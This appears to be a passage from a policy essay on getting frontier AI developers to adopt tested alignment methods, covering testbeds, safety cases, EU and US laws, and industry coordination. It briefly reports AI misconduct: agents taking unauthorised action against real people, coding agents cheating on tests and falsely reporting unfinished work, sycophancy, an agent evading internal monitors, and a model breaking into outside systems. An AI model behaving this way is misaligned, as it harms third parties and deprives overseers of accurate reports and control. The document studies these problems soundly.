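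A government institute would be more independent. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, early access to leading models, and working relationships with three of the main developers. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) lists a Google DeepMind scientist and the head of Redwood Research among the Alignment Project's advisers, so the institute already brings companies and their critics together. But its funding is uncertain, and it lacks a commercial training pipeline. It would also have to keep dangerous models contained. During a routine cybersecurity test in 2026, AI agents run by AISI took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and has since changed its security, but says that work remains.

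An industry body could combine developers' needs and agree on common tests. One candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, which promotes collaboration on safety and which Isaac and Larter say Google DeepMind helped to found. Companies could then share the costs and accept each other's test results. But the body's members would control its budget and publication rules, and they would share an interest in withholding poor results.

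Ralph and colleagues warn that testbeds tend to be "outsiders" to both research and forecasting, and so are vulnerable when budgets are tight. Weather services reduced that risk by placing testbeds beside forecasting centres and leaving the final tests to operational staff. A similar division of work would probably be best for alignment. A government institute would run the open-model stages and publish every result, while each developer would run its own trial and proving ground and report its decision to the institute. An industry body might maintain the list of needs. The open-model stages could begin without any company's permission, since the models, data and code are already public.

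## What would give developers reason to adopt tested methods?

A method can pass every stage of a testbed and still not be used in the next model, because the developer has no duty to act on the result. At the National Hurricane Center, the forecasters who judged a new tool were often the people who had asked for it. An AI developer might want a method because it improves the product, because company rules or the law require evidence of safety, or because other developers use it. Commercial usefulness has the best record so far of getting methods adopted, but it gives developers little reason to fix faults that customers never see.

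### Methods that improve the product

Adam Gleave, who heads the non-profit research group FAR.AI, argued in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that safety methods should be so good that every developer wants them. More companies in more countries were building highly capable models, with little international regulation to bind them. Someone planning an attack can choose the least protected model, so a method that only careful companies use leaves much of that risk in place. Gleave's example of a method every developer wants was reinforcement learning from human feedback. No law requires it, but a developer that didn't use it would be at a disadvantage.

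Developers respond to faults that customers notice. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that it made the news. Gleave also said that companies had worked hard to stop coding agents from cheating on tests, because cheating makes the agents less useful. FAR.AI's engineers still often ran into this cheating, so commercial pressure had not been enough to stop it.

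Customers can only reward developers for improvements they can see. Gleave thinks many people would accept a slightly less capable model if it didn't lie about whether it had finished a task, but they have no way to compare models on this. A testbed could help by publishing these comparisons. That would not work for a fault such as sabotaging safety research, which few customers would ever encounter. Customers may also prefer a worse model, since people often like answers that agree with them.

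A more basic objection is that safety work which improves products also speeds up AI development. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, traces ChatGPT to projects that safety researchers worked on. One was WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Some staff justified it as a way to make models more honest, and a member of the team later described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's success then drew many billions of dollars into AI.

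Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on human feedback, has defended it by arguing that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He has also argued that avoiding human feedback would have created an "overhang", in which people underestimate AI for longer and progress is more abrupt when they catch up.

The essay disputes both. Against the claim about ChatGPT, it cites the finding that contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to one more than 100 times larger, and says the larger model had learned from example answers. But the larger model was plain GPT-3, which had not been trained on example answers, so the result does not test Christiano's claim. The InstructGPT paper has better evidence for the essay's point, because contractors also preferred the reinforcement learning version to an imitation-trained model of the same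 size.

The essay's reply to the overhang argument is stronger. People used the same reasoning to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. Since this reasoning could justify any acceleration, it is little help in deciding which ones are worthwhile. Still, nobody can observe what would have happened without human feedback, and the essay's author is not confident that faster progress has been bad for the world.

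The objection applies more to human feedback, which made a language model usable by the public, than to inoculation prompting, which limits what a model learns from cheating and adds little to its capabilities. Testbeds could report a method's effects on safety and capability separately, so funders could see which they were paying for.

### Company rules and safety cases

The largest developers have safety frameworks, written policies on the dangers they test for and what they must do before going further. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A rule like this gives staff a reason to look for methods that work, without specifying which to use. But the company decides what is sufficient, and its leaders can reject the advice of the internal group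 that oversees the framework.

Some developers want to go further and write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable in a particular use. Regulators and companies already use them in aviation and nuclear power. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

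OpenAI's guidelines come closer to prescribing training methods than most safety rules do. According to 卜's Chinese-language report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, they call for reviewing datasets, adjusting graders, and using AI agents to find and repair training environments that reward cheating. Another team member writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety, then review the safety case, and each can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is responsible for the case, and safety counts in performance reviews.

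This could help with the lack of ownership that often stalls new methods. Suppose a training team has to argue that its coding agent rarely reports unfinished work as finished. A method that did well on a testbed gives the team evidence it needs by a fixed date, and if the team doesn't use the method, the dissenting reviewer can ask why. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice in September, and it has not published examples of methods it adopted because of them.

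In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's controls from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that a model has to pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research to staff use, and another before public release (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026). If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model.

OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it thinks alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm. This is sensible, but it lets staff satisfy much of the policy by improving sandboxes, without changing how they train the model. Alignment matters more once employees start using the model, because it can then reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Before giving employees access, OpenAI tests the model's alignment, partly by replaying past coding work. OpenAI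 would have a clear reason to adopt a method that improves the results of those tests.

The timing of a review also affects which methods can help. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing risk management work before the final training run to reduce the burden. A team that finds a problem just before release can add a filter or a monitor, but it cannot add documents at midtraining without repeating the later training stages.

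Outside inspection shows why written rules are not enough. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that an agent could avoid the monitors in several ways and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs. The test covered only one safeguard, but reading OpenAI's whole framework would not have revealed that the runs were unmonitored.

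A company can also rewrite its own rules, and sometimes it should. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered its safety rulebook outdated and was rewriting it after an unreleased model got into outside systems. But this freedom also lets a company weaken a rule that has become expensive.

### What laws and bills require

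The main EU and US laws and proposals focus on risk assessments, tests, reports and powers to stop a model.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main demands on developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force | Publish a safety framework, report on new models and serious incidents |
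| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Federal evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Before Congress | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Admit government evaluators, accept liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| Amodei's plan | Outline | Assess risks, allow outside tests and embedded evaluators, accept limits on the speed of development |

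The European rules come closest to requiring developers to use alignment methods, because they require them to reduce risks as well as measure them. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, gives examples of ways to reduce risk, such as filtering training data and fine-tuning a model to refuse some requests, but leaves the choice to the developer. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's plan for meeting the EU and Californian rules. The plan includes reports on each model and a reassessment at least every six months.

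These duties mostly concern catastrophes and released models. OpenAI's plan defines systemic risk as a foreseeable incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around oversight. A method that made coding agents more honest about unfinished work might therefore do little to help a developer comply.

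*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares the three American proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but Transformer's summary mentions no training method that developers would have to use. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. This could change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January, although the White House may resist.

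Unlike a test or a report, the liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would make developers pay for the harm their models cause. This would give them a reason to use whatever reduces that harm, and the government would not need to know which method is best. But developers would pay only after the harm had happened and someone had traced it to the model. A very large disaster could also cost more than the company is worth, which weakens the incentive to prevent the worst harms.

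In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a framework for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. The speed limit might make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. The wait would give its staff time to try safety methods but would not require them to use any.

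Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's, could affect adoption more directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants them to help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Such an evaluator could see when a developer dropped a method that had passed a trial. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators.

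*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan found little support outside Anthropic. When Amodei made the earlier proposal in September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected to letting the AI industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Rules written by the leading company could favor that company, which is a good reason for someone else to write them and choose the evaluators, but not a reason to go without evaluators.

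### Requiring a method, a result or an explanation

A law could require developers to use a method that has passed enough tests, but methods become outdated quickly. A law passed in 2023 might have required safety training on ordinary chat, which proved inadequate once models became agents. A legal duty to keep using Anthropic's synthetic dilemmas would likewise have taken up staff time for little benefit.

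If a law required alignment midtraining, developers could also comply in form only. They could use documents without worked examples, which had much less effect in the experiments by Baines and colleagues. Or they could use good documents and then, perhaps by accident, undo most of their effect with a few contradictory examples in later training.

A law could instead require a result, such as a maximum rate of false reports on a test. Developers could then choose their methods and replace them as research improved. But they would have a strong reason to train for the test, so the regulator would need to keep its tests private and renew them often. This approach also would not work for failures too rare to appear in a test of practical size, or for models that recognise the test.

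Both sides would have to do less under a disclosure law. It could make each developer state which alignment methods it used in a release, which tested methods it did not use, and why. Under Britain's corporate governance code, listed companies similarly either follow its provisions or explain why they have not. The list of tested methods could change with the research, without a new law. A regulator could receive the full statement and publish a shorter one, since developers would no doubt object that publishing all of it could help competitors or attackers.

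The weakness of disclosure is that companies may give empty explanations. "The method did not suit our pipeline" would be true of many methods, and a regulator would learn very little from it. A useful explanation would include the size of the trial, the measured loss of capability and the result that led to the decision, all of which an embedded evaluator could check.

The most promising approach seems to be for governments to set required results for common faults that are easy to measure, and to rely on disclosure and inspection for the rest. Mandating a training method makes sense only if the method has kept working across several generations of models, and no published alignment method yet has a public record of doing so.

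### When only some developers adopt

Voluntary adoption may give careless companies an advantage. If nobody enforces safety standards, new safeguards will slow down only the careful companies that adopt them. The faster companies will attract more investment and have better AI to help with their research, so their lead will grow. Eventually the least careful developer could have the most capable models. People who accept this argument conclude that safety research needs to be accompanied by regulation, and some would move money from research to regulation.

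How much force the argument has depends on how much a method slows a developer down. If a company releases a model every *n* weeks and a safeguard adds *w* weeks to each release, its pace falls to

*n* / (*n* + *w*)

of what it was. With ten weeks between releases, an extra week cuts the pace by 9%, or from about 5.2 releases a year to 4.7. A difference like that could add up over several years. But inoculation prompting and alignment midtraining add very little time. A method that also improves the product could even put the careful company ahead.

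The argument therefore applies more to long reviews and pauses than to most alignment methods in use. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, and says the pause hurt its competitive position. The argument also applies to expensive methods such as iterated amplification, which might avoid the weaknesses that cheaper methods share. A company is unlikely to rebuild its training process around such a method if its rivals do not have to.

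Recent history gives the argument mixed support. Anthropic presents itself as a careful developer, yet Karpf described it in September as winning the race. Its commercial success could mean either that being careful puts a developer at little disadvantage or that Anthropic was less careful than it says.

Amodei replies that careful companies can lead others to follow their example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy published safety methods, and employees and customers may prefer a company that uses them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. This is an anecdote from someone with a stake in the conclusion. The tactic would also work only for practices that recruits have heard about, which excludes most details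 of a training recipe. Amodei admits that the overall strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the field.

There is better evidence that publishing a method encourages developers to adopt it. Meta adopted direct preference optimisation from a Stanford paper, and Google DeepMind tried to copy Anthropic's midtraining. But DeepMind's team had trouble getting it to work, so a description of a method may not be enough. Sharing the documents, settings and failed attempts would make copying much easier, but the publisher would give up more of its advantage.

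Developers could also agree to act together. They have made voluntary safety commitments since the international summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and OpenAI (2025) reported its own progress on them. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards for more capable AI, under which developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The reasoning resembles the argument about uneven adoption. A company that holds back alone falls behind its rivals, but it falls behind much less if they follow the same rule.

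OpenAI suggests using perplexity as one measure of when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and lower is better. The measure is hard to dispute, but it tracks capability, not alignment. It could help decide when a developer needs to prove that its safeguards work, but it can't show whether they work.

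OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate first that people can monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company has not specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a fair description until someone specifies these details.

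Competition law may be another obstacle, because rivals that agree to slow down could look like a cartel restricting supply. Amodei says some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. OpenAI says it will work with other developers on voluntary standards whether or not governments help. It also supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

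An agreement on testing methods would be a smaller step and might raise fewer legal problems, because it would not limit what anyone sells. Each developer could promise that when a method passes the open-model stages of a testbed, it will try the method in its own pipeline within two releases and publish its decision. A company could still reject a method it found useless. Each trial would cost a company perhaps $750,000, based on the invented example above, but none would fall behind by testing because all of them would pay.
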